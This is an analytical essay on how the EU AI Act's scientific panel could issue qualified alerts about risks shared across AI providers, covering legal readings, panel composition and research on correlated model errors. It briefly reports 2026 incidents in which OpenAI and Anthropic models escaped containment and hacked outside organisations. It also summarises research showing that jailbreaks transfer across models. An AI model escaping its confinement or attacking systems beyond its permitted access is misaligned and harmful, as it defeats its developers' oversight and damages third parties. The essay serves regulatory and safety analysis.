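# Qualified alerts from the EU AI Act's scientific panel and risks that span several AI providers

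## What a qualified alert is and who can issue it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the European Commission enforce that chapter. Under Article 90, the panel can formally warn the Commission about a model by sending it a qualified alert.

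Only the panel can issue a qualified alert, and a majority of the panel has to adopt it, with reasons. Unlike with ordinary expert advice, the Commission's AI Office then has to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers over the company concerned, which include demanding documents, testing the model and requesting changes. Other people can report suspected breaches through a Complaint Tool and a Whistleblower Tool, both of which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions, but these reports are not qualified alerts.

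### The provider, the AI Office, the AI Board and the panel

A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. OpenAI and Anthropic are providers, but a bank that uses Claude in its customer service is not a provider of the model. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models. It is part of the Commission, and every reference to it in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, has no vote on an alert, but the AI Office has to inform it before taking measures in response to one.

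The scientific panel advises the AI Office, and national authorities when they ask for help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for its work. Members may decide at any time to prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the AI Office does not control when the process starts. But the AI Office jointly runs the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only on the secretariat's proposal and with its agreement. Members also earn a fee only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an alert they start themselves appears to be unpaid.

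### The two grounds for an alert

Much of the Act's treatment of general-purpose AI models depends on the term "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines more narrowly than everyday usage does. The risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other firms build on it and the people who use them. For example, a model that could guide thousands of people through an attack on a power grid plausibly poses a systemic risk, but a chatbot that gives one customer bad tax advice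 does not.

Under Article 90(1), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose AI model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions of Article 51, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel does not have to prove either ground.

The panel can issue an alert to warn that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk. It can also issue one under Article 51 if it suspects that a model belongs in the Act's stricter class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of models in that class have to assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A model can fall under one ground without the other. A model with modest capabilities and one dangerous flaw might pose a concrete risk but fall far short of the stricter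 class, and a very capable new model might belong in that class before anyone has identified a particular danger in it.

A model enters the stricter class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission makes that decision taking into account criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's number of parameters, the size of its training data and its number of registered users. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, according to a summary in the European Commission's *Article 51*, based on the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026. An alert on this ground can therefore lead to a change in a model's legal status.

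The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach this threshold. The European Commission has put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The Commission can update the threshold as technology advances.

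Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the presumption is open to challenge. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a provider may show that its model does not present a systemic risk despite crossing the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). An efficiently trained model can also stay below 10^25 and still perform as well as the best models. Providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so an alert under Article 51 is probably most useful for a capable model that has stayed under it.

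### Four kinds of cross-provider risk

The drafters of Article 90 wrote both grounds about "a" general-purpose AI model, and how far that wording can stretch is a matter of legal interpretation. Some risks do not fit it comfortably. A cross-provider risk, to use a name that does not appear in the Act, is a risk that nobody can judge properly by examining one provider's model alone. It can arise in at least four ways, here with invented examples:

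- A shared cause: several providers hire the same contractor to run their safety tests, and one mistake in the contractor's set-up gives all of their models access to the open internet.
- A shared weakness: a single form of words gets past the safeguards of many models, because their developers trained them in similar ways.
- Interaction: shopping and pricing agents built on different providers' models react to one another until prices settle at a level that no firm chose.
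- Accumulation: each of a dozen models writes a tolerable number of fake submissions to public consultations, and together they swamp the consultations.

These kinds of risk can overlap, but they call for different evidence and remedies. If a contractor made the mistake, the contractor's work may need to be fixed rather than any model. When the risk comes from agents interacting, every model might pass all of its own provider's tests. When risk accumulates across providers, each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

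The Commission has already faced a case where the distinction matters. After a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, to which the panel had contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every instance in which the companies' models had breached containment, meaning they got out of the environment meant to confine them. Similar breaches at two companies might come from a common supplier, a common tendency in the models, or unrelated causes. An investigator with only one company's answers could not tell which.

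### The sixty members and the national quotas

The European Commission announced the panel's 60 members, the most that the implementing regulation allows, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission had asked applicants for a doctorate or equivalent experience, and for expertise in fields such as model evaluation, risk assessment, cybersecurity and measuring training computation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The Commission formally appoints both on the panel's recommendation.

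Selection depended on nationality as well as expertise. Each EU member state can have at most three seats, as can Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) members that belong to the European Economic Area. Each country is also guaranteed at least one seat, provided it has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Nationals of these countries must together hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60.

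*Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) criticised these quotas seven months before the appointment. Kai Zenner runs the office of Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, but wrote in a personal capacity. By his account, the member states had to approve the implementing regulation and used that power to press the Commission into national quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply someone ready to deal with the most advanced AI, and he urged the Commission to use the exception for missing expertise. He wanted world-class researchers wherever they came from, especially independent evaluators who had uncovered models' abilities and risks while working outside the AI companies. He also wanted members in their twenties and thirties rather than "a panel of retirees".

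The panel's membership only partly bears out Zenner's view. Going by the nationalities on the Commission's list, 49 members come from the EU or the EFTA states in the EEA, and 11 come from elsewhere. Zenner counted Switzerland towards the four-fifths, but the regulation does not, so the one Swiss member is among the 11. All 27 member states have a national on the panel, and of the EFTA states in the EEA only Liechtenstein has none, so the Commission made little or no use of the exception. But the panel also includes the sort of people Zenner asked for. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, is a member. So are Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Both organisations test advanced models for dangerous behaviour.

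One reason the quotas did less damage than Zenner feared may be that they are based on nationality rather than place of work. Three Italians sit on the panel, but Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* noted that only one of them, Walter Quattrociocchi, lives and works in Italy; the other two are at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Cambridge lists five panel members who work or used to work at its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and they are nationals of five different EU states.

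None of this refutes him. Hundreds of people applied, and outsiders cannot compare those the Commission chose with those it turned down. The Commission filled 11 of the 12 seats open to nationals of other countries, which suggests the four-fifths rule nearly limited its choice. His wish for younger members is harder to check against a list of names and nationalities.

### Independence from providers

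Article 10 of the implementing regulation requires experts to be independent of every provider of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model. During their term, they may not be employed by such a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The quoted phrase could mean that only contracts posing such a risk are banned, or it could explain why all contracts are banned. In its call for applications, the European Commission (2025) left the phrase out and barred any contractual relationship. But nearly everyone who studies these models has an account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an account is a contract, so a total ban would disqualify nearly all of them. The regulation's qualified wording is legally binding and seems to be the only workable version.

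Eligibility is hard to judge for members who work at organisations that evaluate models, because these organisations may test a model under an agreement with its provider, sometimes for money. Article 10 concerns the expert's own employment and contracts. Read literally, it leaves a salaried evaluator eligible even if the employer's clients include a provider, but a researcher who had personally signed a paid testing contract with a provider would have a much weaker claim to eligibility. The text does not settle the position of someone who both runs an evaluation organisation and signs its contracts.

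Disclosure is the main safeguard for these people. Every expert must declare any interest that may compromise their independence, or that others might reasonably think does, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration whenever something changes. An employer's contract with a provider is clearly such an interest. The European Commission publishes the declarations with the members' biographies. The secretariat must identify and manage conflicts, the Commission takes them into account when it assigns tasks, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks the rules. The regulation itself has no rule on whether a member with a declared interest must abstain when the panel votes on an alert.

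People disagree about whether disclosure is enough. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic work to gain indirect influence over regulators, and that the Commission cannot manage conflicts of interest in such an environment. It also warned, citing a pharmaceuticals case as precedent, that if the panel is not objectively impartial, providers will challenge decisions in court and win. Zenner, by contrast, wrote that the best people in the field often have ties to industry through research grants or testing contracts, and that this need not matter as long as enough members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group.

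The trade-off between independence and expertise is especially difficult for risks that span several providers. An evaluator who has tested several companies' models is better placed than most to notice the same flaw in all of them, but is also more likely to have dealings with more than one of those companies. Excluding such people would protect the panel against the legal challenge that ICCL fears, but the panel would lose much of the knowledge it needs to spot these risks.

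Article 10 restricts panel members' ties to providers but not their ties to the Commission. Verdict reported in August 2026 that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, had become Lead Scientific Adviser, and in November the Commission still listed him as a panel member. Under the Act, members may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their panel work, presumably including the AI Office.

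### When the power began

The Commission adopted the implementing regulation on 7 March 2025, took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, and announced the members on 1 June 2026. The members could not issue alerts until 2 August 2026, when Article 90 and the Act's other provisions on supervising providers took effect, a year after the providers' own duties. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but kept the August 2026 start date for oversight of general-purpose AI models.

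No qualified alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November covers the AI Office's first enforcement actions and the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons risks and loss of control, but does not mention an alert. However, Article 12 of the implementing regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material, and does not name qualified alerts. The panel could therefore have sent an alert, and the AI Office could have closed it, without public notice.

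## Whether the legal grounds cover a risk that spans several providers

Article 90 of the AI Act is worded for one model made by one provider. Other parts of the Act refer to the risks of models in the plural, and the Act leaves open which wording controls when several companies' models create a risk between them. The panel can probably issue an alert about such a risk if it can name each model and explain what that model contributes. This would cover most risks from shared causes and shared weaknesses, and some from interaction, but few that accumulate across providers.

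Nobody appears to have published an interpretation of Article 90 on this point, whether in a court ruling, Commission guideline or commentary. The three readings below are therefore based only on the Act's wording and purpose.

### Singular and plural in the Act

The concrete-risk ground in Article 90(1)(a) and the Article 51 ground in Article 90(1)(b) are both worded in the singular, and so is Article 90(3)(a). As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 90*, that provision also requires every alert to indicate the point of contact of "the provider" of the model concerned. Recital 163, where the drafters explained the alert power, uses the singular too.

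The plural appears in three nearby places. Article 68(3)(a)(i), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tasks the panel with alerting the AI Office to "possible systemic risks at Union level of general-purpose AI models". The title of Article 90 is "Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel". Article 92(1)(b), according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the AI Office conduct evaluations to investigate systemic risks of "models", particularly after an alert on the concrete-risk ground.

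These plurals are weaker evidence than they look, because they describe the panel's task in general and do not show that a single alert can cover several models. Article 68 requires the panel to carry out this task "in accordance with Article 90", which uses the singular. Article 92 also uses the singular when it empowers the AI Office to evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

But the argument from the singulars is not much stronger. Legislation often uses the singular for a rule that applies to any number of cases, and all 24 language versions of the Act have equal force, so a court would give little weight to an English "a". The contact-point rule in Article 90(3)(a) is also loosely drafted. It refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", the Act's stricter class. Yet one purpose of an alert is to prompt the Commission to put a model into that class, and the model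 may not be in it until the Commission decides. Read literally, the rule would block some of the alerts that Article 51 expressly provides for. A court that declined to read it literally on that point would have less reason to insist that "the provider" means only one.

The Parliament and Council did not clarify this in 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), their amending law left Articles 3(65), 51 and 68 unchanged. It also created a new procedure that uses similar singular wording: a national authority that wants the AI Office to examine certain AI systems must give "the name of the provider or the deployer concerned". Few people would read this as preventing an authority from raising concerns about two companies, though at most it might have to send a separate request for each.

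### Whether a concrete risk must also be systemic

Article 90(1)(a) requires a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" and omits the word "systemic". Read literally, it does not require the risk to meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). But the title of Article 90, the panel's task in Article 68 and the evaluation power in Article 92 all link these alerts to systemic risk. If a court gave more weight to that context than to the literal wording, the panel would need to suspect a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

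This could matter more than the choice between singular and plural for many cross-provider risks, which often come from how many people use the models. Cheaper models may contribute as much to these risks as the best ones.

Two parts of the Act support a looser reading of the requirement. First, under Article 3(65) a risk can have the necessary impact on the EU market because of the models' "reach", and the definition refers to models in the plural throughout. Second, Recital 110 lists false content and disinformation as examples of systemic risk, and models well behind the frontier can produce both. "Specific to" can therefore hardly be meant to exclude everything that a weaker model could also do. It may mean something closer to "made significantly worse by". But the ordinary meaning of "specific to" is narrower, and recitals can only guide the interpretation of an article, not override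 it.

### Three readings of Article 90

On the *single-model reading*, only a risk that the panel can trace to one model qualifies. The best textual argument for this reading rests on the verb "poses". If a model is harmless until it interacts with other models, the combination poses the risk. The argument from purpose is that, in fairness, a provider should be able to tell what its own model is supposed to have done, because an alert can lead to formal demands on the provider, backed by fines. The panel could still send alerts about several models, but each alert would have to meet the legal grounds on its own.

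On the *named-contribution reading*, a cross-provider risk qualifies if the panel names each model concerned and shows what it contributes. Article 90(3) lists what an alert must contain "at least", so the panel may give five contact points instead of one. It may also include any other information it considers relevant, such as how other companies' models behave. In normal usage, something can pose a risk jointly with something else. Two lorries parked opposite each other on a narrow road both pose a hazard, even if traffic could get past either one alone. The purpose of the procedure also supports this reading, since a risk at Union level should not escape it merely because two companies share responsibility, and each company would still learn what it had to answer for.

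On the *collective reading*, one alert may address the combined risk of several models without dividing it among them. This reading relies on the plurals in Articles 68 and 3(65). Recital 110 also gives it some support, because it mentions the danger of a chain reaction that affects an entire city or field of activity, and such a chain could easily run through several companies' products. The argument from purpose is that independent experts can notice patterns that no provider can see in its own tests, and that a warning system which excluded those patterns would waste their expertise.

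The European Commission's descriptions of the panel lean towards the collective reading. *AI Scientific Panel* lists "alerting the AI Office to systemic risks" among the panel's core responsibilities and "emergent systemic risks" among its areas of expertise. *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) says the panel would alert the AI Office to "emerging risks". I would not put much weight on either, since they are short public summaries whose writers were probably not thinking about this question.

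The named-contribution reading seems the most convincing of the three. The single-model reading in effect adds the word "alone" to Article 90(1)(a), while the collective reading makes the words "a general-purpose AI model" almost redundant. A cautious panel could avoid part of this dispute by adopting a separate alert for each model, with a shared annex on what connects them. That would satisfy even the single-model reading for any model that is dangerous by itself.

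The legal risk of reading the panel's power broadly also looks modest. Article 92(1)(b) lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, which implies that it can do so without one. If the panel read its power too broadly, a provider could object to the alert but would still have to show that the investigation depended on it.

### The readings applied to the four kinds of risk

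The table applies the readings to the invented examples from the previous section. The answers assume the harm is large enough to count at Union level.

| Kind of risk | Single-model reading | Named-contribution reading | Collective reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause: a testing contractor's mistake gives several models internet access | Partly: a separate alert for each model, with the common cause as background | Yes | Yes |
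| Shared weakness: one form of words defeats many models' safeguards | Yes, one model at a time | Yes | Yes |
| Interaction: pricing agents push each other's prices up | No, unless one model is dangerous by itself | Sometimes, if the panel can show what each model adds | Probably |
| Accumulation: a dozen models' fake submissions swamp public consultations | No | Rarely | Perhaps |

A shared weakness is the easiest case for the legal grounds to cover. If a single sentence can get dangerous instructions out of a model, that model poses a risk whether or not other companies' models have the same fault. Finding the fault in those models is still relevant, because it suggests that the fault comes from a common training method and that a fix at one company will not be enough.

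Even when the contractor is the shared cause, the risk depends on the models' capabilities, because a capable model can use the internet connection to attack other systems, while a weak one might do nothing with it. An alert cannot easily reach the contractor, who is not a provider and whose contact details Article 90(3)(a) does not require. The panel could describe the contractor's mistake in the alert, but the AI Office would have to pursue it through the providers that hired the contractor.

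Risks from interaction and accumulation fit the legal grounds worst because each model may be harmless when tested by itself. The two differ in how easily the panel can show that a model contributed. Suppose two shops use pricing agents that run on different providers' models, and prices fall when either shop switches to ordinary software. Each model is then a cause of the high prices in the usual sense that the harm would not have happened without it. The panel could demonstrate that in an experiment and name both models.

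This test fails for accumulation. Suppose officials can filter out 3,000 fake submissions to a consultation, and each of twelve models produces 400. The 4,800 fakes overwhelm the consultation. If any one model were removed, 4,400 would remain, which is still too many, so every provider can truthfully say that its model made no difference to the outcome. The panel could answer that each model supplied a twelfth of the fakes, but it would then need to argue that a twelfth is enough to "pose" a risk at Union level, and Article 90 sets no minimum share. If one model had produced 3,500 of the fakes, the panel could name that model.

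The requirement of high-impact capabilities, if it applies, makes an alert harder to justify in both examples. Older models can write fake submissions, and simple pricing software can react to a competitor's prices. The panel would therefore need evidence that advanced capabilities made a real difference, such as that the agents worked out a pricing strategy simpler programs could not, or that officials could no longer tell the fakes from letters by real people. The collective reading would not remove this requirement.

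Recital 110's phrase "the effects of interaction and tool use" offers only slight support for treating interactions among several models as one risk. The recital's examples are a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure, so the drafters seem to have meant a model's interaction with the world.

### Whether "concrete identifiable" excludes diffuse risks

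The words "concrete" and "identifiable" describe the risk and do not obviously limit how many sources it may have. A natural interpretation is that the panel must be able to state what harm it fears and how that harm would happen, so a general worry about AI would not be enough. The panel does not have to wait for the harm to occur, because it needs only a reason to suspect the risk, and its task under Article 68 covers "possible" systemic risks.

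A risk can therefore be concrete even when it has many sources. In the case of the swamped consultation, the panel can say which consultations are vulnerable and how many fake submissions would overwhelm them. A slow decline in people's trust in what they read online would also have many models contributing to it, but there would be no particular event or group of victims to point to. Although such a decline may well be a serious problem, it would be hard to call it concrete and identifiable.

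Another EU body has already issued a warning about advanced models as a group. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, adopted its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* on 25 June 2026. The Board argued that defensive efforts by single entities "would be insufficient" and called for a coordinated response by AI providers, software companies, financial institutions and authorities, among others. So a warning can be fairly specific about the danger without tying it to one company's model. But the Board works under a different law, in which "systemic" refers to the stability of the whole financial system, whereas Article 3(65) of the AI Act ties the risk to what the models can do.

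### What the Article 51 ground adds

An alert under Article 90(1)(b) can bring another provider under the stricter duties, but it cannot combine several providers' models into one risk. Article 51 covers whether a single model is capable or influential enough for the stricter class. The Commission applies the annex's criteria to one model at a time and does not add up users across models. These criteria include the kinds of input and output the model handles and its reach in the EU market (*Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

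The ground can still help with a cross-provider risk. Suppose three companies' shopping agents interact badly, and only two of the underlying models are in the stricter class. An alert about the third model could lead the Commission to designate it, and its provider would then also have to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Designation would also let the AI Office evaluate the model under Article 92(1)(b), which applies only to models in the stricter class.

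But each provider would still assess its own model, so all three could miss a danger that appears only when the three agents interact. The panel would have to explain the connection in an alert on the concrete-risk ground, or persuade the AI Office to examine the models together. An alert under Article 51 must also describe the model accurately. The panel cannot ask the Commission to designate a weak model just because that would make a wider problem easier to study.

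### Models still in internal testing

In October 2026, a dispute arose over whether the Act covers a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question in reporting on the Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported lawyers' view that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the panel may be unable to issue an alert about some of the most dangerous models, no matter how many providers have them.

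The exemption is in Article 2(8). As Apollo Research quotes it, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 3(63) may be an even bigger obstacle for the panel, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 90 covers only general-purpose AI models. The Digital Omnibus changed other parts of Articles 2 and 3 but not these.

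The Commission holds that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, defended this position in October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that the Commission considers the life cycle to run from the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, through all later development, deployment and use. This is consistent with Recital 110, under which systemic risks can arise "along the entire lifecycle of the model". The duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model has passed the computation threshold also supports this reading, because a model can pass the threshold long before anyone outside the company can use it.

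The life-cycle argument is strongest for a model that the provider later releases, or for a test version that shares a pre-training run with a released model. The provider is then responsible for the released model's risks, and the testing is part of that model's history. The argument is much weaker for a model that never leaves the company. A recital about when risks can arise does not establish that such a model is within the Act's scope, and Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that the Commission's guidelines on its approach are technically non-binding.

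Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, sets out four other possible arguments for covering unreleased models in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, each of which would bring models that companies deploy internally within the Act, and examines the objections. One argument treats a developer as "putting into service" an AI system when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU. Use by staff in California alone would not obviously count. This argument also depends on the rules for AI systems, and Apollo Research acknowledges that uncertainties remain for general-purpose models.

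Apollo Research also reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so a company would lose the exemption once its engineers use a model for their daily work. That distinction seems reasonable, but it does not settle the October cases. A model under test in a closed environment is closer to the exempt activity than one that writes the company's software. Apollo Research accepts that internal models are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, whereas California's SB 53 expressly mentions internal deployment.

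Another route depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission's examples include some use in internal processes, according to Freshfields. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says that a model used only internally is generally outside the Act, unless it is essential for providing a product or service or affects individuals' rights. A research model that helps to build a company's commercial models might be essential, and a model that breaks into a system holding personal data might affect people's rights. Both arguments are plausible, but they apply an exception about ordinary business use to accidents in testing.

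The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's rules on such testing are about planned trials of AI systems, and the developers did not plan for their models to escape. This weakens the argument that a test became real-world testing once the model reached the open internet.

I think the Commission has a good case when models reach the market and a doubtful one when they never do. The difference could matter in practice, because OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) opens with that finding and argues that companies cannot assume unreleased models are out of scope.

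The panel may be able to work around part of the problem. It could issue an alert about a provider's released model and include the behaviour of an unreleased one as relevant information under Article 90(3)(c). It would need a reason to think that the two behave alike, such as a shared pre-training run or similar results in the same tests. The same approach could work across companies. If one provider's released model and another's research model both escaped in similar ways, the panel could name the released model and use the other incident as evidence. But the second provider would not be a subject of the alert unless one of its released models gave similar grounds for suspicion.

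## Evidence that a risk spans several providers

The panel needs evidence that something connects several providers' models before it can name them in one alert. The evidence can fall well short of proof, because Article 90 requires only a reason to suspect a risk. But the panel has to state its reasons, and similar problems at several companies are a weak reason if the similarity could be a coincidence.

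How much outsiders can show depends on the kind of risk. They can find shared weaknesses by testing models that anyone can pay to use. The companies themselves hold most of the evidence of a shared cause. Evidence about interaction comes mainly from simulations. Accumulation seems the hardest to document, because someone has to work out how much each provider's model contributed.

### Why five separate assessments can miss a common cause

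Suppose that five providers each face a 2% chance per year of a serious failure. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Each provider has a 98% chance of getting through the year without a failure. If failures are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.98^5, or about 90.4%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. On the same assumption, the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.02^5, or about 3 in a billion.

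Now suppose that all five providers hire the same testing contractor, which has a 2% chance each year of making a mistake that causes all five to fail, and that nothing else can cause a failure. The chance of at least one failure in a given year is then 2%, and so is the chance of five failures.

Reality could also lie in between. In the middle row of the table, the contractor has a 1% chance of causing all five providers to fail, and each has a further chance of about 1% of failing on its own.

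| Cause of the failures | At least one provider fails | Two or more fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 0.4% | About 3 in a billion |
| Partly shared | 5.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Wholly shared | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Someone who assesses a single provider will arrive at 2% in every row, however thorough the work. If five assessors each sent the AI Office a correct report on one provider, the five reports would be the same whichever row was true. From those reports, the AI Office could conclude only that the chance of all five providers failing together is between zero and 2%. Narrowing that range requires comparing the providers, for example by asking each one who runs its tests.

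In this example, a shared cause makes it less likely that a year will have any failure. It is still dangerous because, when a failure happens, customers have no unaffected provider to switch to.

The AI Office would learn little by waiting for failures to happen. The chance of ten years without a failure would be 36% if the causes were independent and 82% if they were wholly shared, so a decade without failures would not be evidence against a common cause. A year with two or more failures is more informative, since it is about five times as likely with a wholly shared cause as with independent ones. But that comparison depends on failures being rare. If each provider had a 20% chance of failing each year, two or more would fail in about 26% of years by coincidence. The panel therefore needs some idea of how common an incident is before it treats two similar ones, such as the 2026 containment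 breaches, as a sign of a common cause.

### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the concern in 2021. If every bank used the same model to assess loan applications, they would all misjudge the same applicants. The question for the panel is whether models from different companies are similar enough to have the same effect.

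Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On HELM this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. On the other leaderboard the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

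When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company. The errors of more accurate models also overlapped more, even when the models had different developers and architectures. Customers who buy from several leading providers may therefore get less variety than they think. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. A panel member who found a similar overlap would have a good reason to ask both companies where their models came from.

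*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges these results, although Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. It points out that some questions are harder than others, so two students who both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong have not necessarily copied from each other. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, using data from the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs.

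The adjustment can also hide real similarity, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the affected questions look hard. When the sample contained only OpenAI's models, they appeared almost uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues concluded that they could not yet tell whether the HELM models were independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so any figure for how alike two models are depends on the baseline chosen.

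This dispute matters more for the remedy than for an alert. If a hospital uses one company's model to check another's, and both miss the same dangerous drug interaction, the patient is in the same danger whether the cause was shared training data or a hard question. But a flaw that came from shared training data might be fixable at its source, while a question that is hard for every model may need a human to check the answer.

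*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a way to screen models for similarity without the providers' help. Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a file-compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers used that saving, corrected for how often each character appears, to measure how alike two models are. They then checked whether models that were alike also failed alike on ten unrelated sets of test questions.

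More similar models were modestly more likely to share wrong answers. Excess agreement on wrong answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. After the researchers controlled for the models' capability and for similarity in the meaning of their answers, the correlation between diversity and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative in all ten sets but clearly distinguishable from zero in only four. The correction for chance allows for tempting wrong answers, but it appears to use each model's overall error rate, so it may not fully account for hard questions. The method also compares only two models at a time and cannot show why they are alike. It could help the panel decide which models to test together, but a correlation this weak would not support an alert by itself.

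Shared errors also weaken the common safeguard of having several models do the same job and going with the majority. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote code for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if failures were independent. A majority vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures.

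### Attacks that work on several models

Testing models directly is a simpler way to show a dangerous shared weakness than any of these statistics. If a panel member finds a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) that works on five providers' models, those five results show the weakness is shared. The panel does not need to establish how similar the models are in general. Research on similarity helps support the separate claim that the next jailbreak will probably work across these models too.

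*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested how well a fixed set of jailbreaks transferred between 20 models that anyone can download. The models came from three families, and the tests covered all 380 pairings of a source model with a target model. When two models processed language in similar ways, an attack that was strong against one tended to work on the other, with no exceptions among very similar pairs. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so a difference in design does not guarantee safety. The study does not directly show how far this holds for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, which may have extra filters.

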